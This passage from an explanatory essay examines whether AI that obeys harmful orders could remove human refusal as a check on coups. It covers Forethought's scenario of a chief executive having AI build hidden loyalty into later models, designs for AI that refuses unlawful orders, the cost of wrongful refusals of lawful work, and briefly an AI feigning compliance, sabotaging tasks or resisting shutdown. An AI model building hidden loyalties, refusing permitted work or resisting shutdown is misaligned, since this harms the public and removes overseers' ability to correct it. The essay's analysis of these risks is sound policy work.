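The researchers didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, and they ran the models without the content filters that companies often add. A harder problem is that the models' training text includes descriptions of Milgram's work. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), which simulated Milgram's experiment with an early language model, added a new obedience scenario for this reason.

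*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that some classic psychological effects appeared in models only when researchers named the experiment. Giving the model a persona in a single sentence could remove or reverse an effect. A model in the teacher's position may therefore be continuing a familiar story, and could behave differently if it controlled a real device. This is less of a problem for the purchasing test because it looks like ordinary office work.

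### What replacing people could remove

If AI systems carry out more harmful instructions than people do, this matters most where they replace soldiers, officials and staff at AI companies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that replacing these people with loyal AI would remove one of the main limits on those in power.

They point out that even dictators depend on other people. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to issue orders and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's jobs, and strikes would then have little effect. Leaders would benefit from making such AI obey them, and their existing authority would help them do so.

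One of Forethought's scenarios involves robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In another, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system. The system follows any legal instruction, because managers say further ethical limits would reduce productivity. The chief executive could then tell it to build hidden loyalty to him into the company's next models. No engineer would be there to refuse or report it, and a military might later buy those models.

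The argument applies even if only part of an army is automated, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out. But it assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategic planning. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't think blind obedience is inevitable, because they expect strong pressure to make government AI follow the law. They fear, however, that a war or an arms race could lead to rushed deployment with weak safeguards.

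### How often human refusal has worked

Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders "a crucial check on power" throughout history. In Moscow in August 1991, for example, members of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. In Seoul in 2024, officers who stalled gave lawmakers time to vote to lift martial law.

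Refusal has also failed to stop harmful instructions from being carried out. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army units, refused to lead it against protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him, and his troops went in under other officers. Robodebt continued for years after officials had objected to it.

No one appears to have counted how often refusal stops a harmful order. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, two political scientists, counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. The failures don't show how often soldiers refused, because coups fail for many reasons, including bad planning. Soldiers who join a coup are disobeying their lawful commanders, so human disobedience can destroy a democracy as well as protect one.

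A president who expects the army to refuse an order may never give it. Counting refusals would miss these cases, where the check works best. This deterrence may partly explain why coup attempts are rare in established democracies, but it's hard to separate from other explanations, such as leaders not wanting a coup.

The obedience experiments suggest that most people comply with harmful instructions in the right setting, but refusals by a few people in important positions can be enough to stop an order. People in a large group also have different consciences, which makes it more likely that someone will refuse. If an order needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, there is a 99% chance that at least one will refuse. If 100 copies of one model do the work instead, and the model has the same 5% chance of refusing but all copies respond in the same way, the chance of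 any refusal is 5%.

Identical responses could also make refusal a stronger check on leaders. Xu's superiors found other officers, and the minister in the debt case could ask a deputy. If a model reliably refused an order, every copy would refuse, and the leader would need a different model or people willing to do the work. The effect of replacing people with AI therefore depends on whether developers can make it refuse reliably and whether leaders can change it afterwards.

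### AI built to refuse unlawful orders

Some legal scholars want AI agents to have a general duty to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to act illegally even when breaking the law would benefit their principals. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human agent who breaks the law for an employer remains responsible for it, partly so that employers can't profit by having others break the law for them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes an emerging field of research, legal alignment, on whether and why AI agents should obey the law.

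The evidence that developers can build such agents is limited. In tests by Köbis et al. and Okamoto et al., written prohibitions reduced rule-breaking but usually didn't end it. The researchers only added text to a prompt, and training a model to refuse might work better. No one appears to have published a test of leading models on a realistic set of unlawful government orders.

Even a model that always refused illegal orders would first have to identify them. Forethought asks how much legal risk an AI should accept, what it should do when two authorities disagree about the law, and how it should act without enough context. The captain in the targeting example lacked the facts to tell whether her order was lawful, and software in her place would have the same problem. A leader could also use AI to write a persuasive legal justification.

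Narrow rules avoid some of this difficulty, as the rule about flight permissions did for the colonel in Seoul. Developers could train a system to withhold clearance from any military flight with no stated purpose, and test it on thousands of cases. Prohibitions on specific acts also worked better than general ones in the experiments on cheating. But a list of rules covers only what its writers foresaw, and someone planning a coup can read the list to find what it leaves out.

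Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, describe three ways to build a machine that can refuse:

- Developers give it a fixed list of commands, situations or users to refuse.
- It runs a series of checks when something about a command passes a set threshold. The checks ask whether the task is feasible, safe, acceptable under law and ethics, and efficient.
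- It runs the checks on a random selection of commands and learns from the results when it should check others.

A fixed list is the easiest to explain and test, but it works poorly for anything new. Learning could cover more situations, but it makes it harder to predict which commands the machine will refuse.

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should always give reasons for refusing, and that people should be able to overrule it in many cases. Under their proposal, a user who shows authority and accepts liability could overrule a refusal based on law or ethics, but not one based on danger to other people nearby. In one of their examples, a passenger wants a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to get to a hospital quickly. Letting the passenger overrule the taxi seems reasonable in that case.

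The same rule would undo the check that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want to keep. A president attempting a coup has authority and will accept liability, because he expects to control the courts if he wins. The safety check might still stop an order to shoot lawmakers, but orders to cut off their phones or freeze their bank accounts would probably fail only the legal check, so he could overrule it. For a government's AI system, someone other than the person giving the order, such as a judge, would need to hold the power to overrule.

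| Design | Unlawful order | Lawful order wrongly classed as unlawful | Lawful but harmful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys its principal | Carries it out | Carries it out | Carries it out |
| Refuses illegal orders unless the user insists | Carries it out if the user insists | Carries it out if the user insists | Carries it out |
| Refuses illegal orders unless a judge approves | Refuses | Refuses until a judge approves | Carries it out |
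| Refuses whatever its training classes as wrong | Usually refuses | Refuses | May refuse |

An AI system that refuses only unlawful instructions would still carry out some that human staff would object to. Colleen Taylor objected to Robodebt because the debts were wrong, even though her department insisted that the scheme was lawful. A system that accepted the department's legal opinion would have sent the notices, as many staff did.

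### Machines that refuse lawful orders

Designers could also train AI to refuse orders that are harmful but legal. The objection is that a machine that refuses its lawful principal can itself be dangerous. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) bases a version of this objection on the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit. An AI agent that follows its developer's idea of harmlessness at the user's expense falls short of what the law expects of a human agent. The paper proposes that AI should be loyal to its principal except when an action would break the law.

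The Pentagon similarly objected that Anthropic's limits could let an unelected company veto lawful decisions. This objection becomes stronger as more government work depends on AI, because a refusal built into a widely used model could stop an entire service.

Wrongful refusals would be common even with an accurate system, because most orders are lawful. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a system refuses 95% of unlawful orders and only 1% of lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 9,999. About 99% of its refusals would be mistakes, and its users would soon demand a way to bypass them. Limiting refusals to a few grave acts, such as firing on civilians or detaining legislators, would interrupt users far less often. But it would allow smaller abuses, including most of those described in earlier sections.

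Refusal is less dangerous if the AI system does nothing beyond refusing. If it declines a task, explains why and stops, people can still do the work themselves, ask a judge or switch it off. A fault in its training could be very hard to correct if the system instead pretended to comply, sabotaged the task or resisted being switched off. Developers can aim for open refusal without these other behaviours. But stopping is itself harmful when a missile is on its way, so the most urgent uses would need approval in advance.
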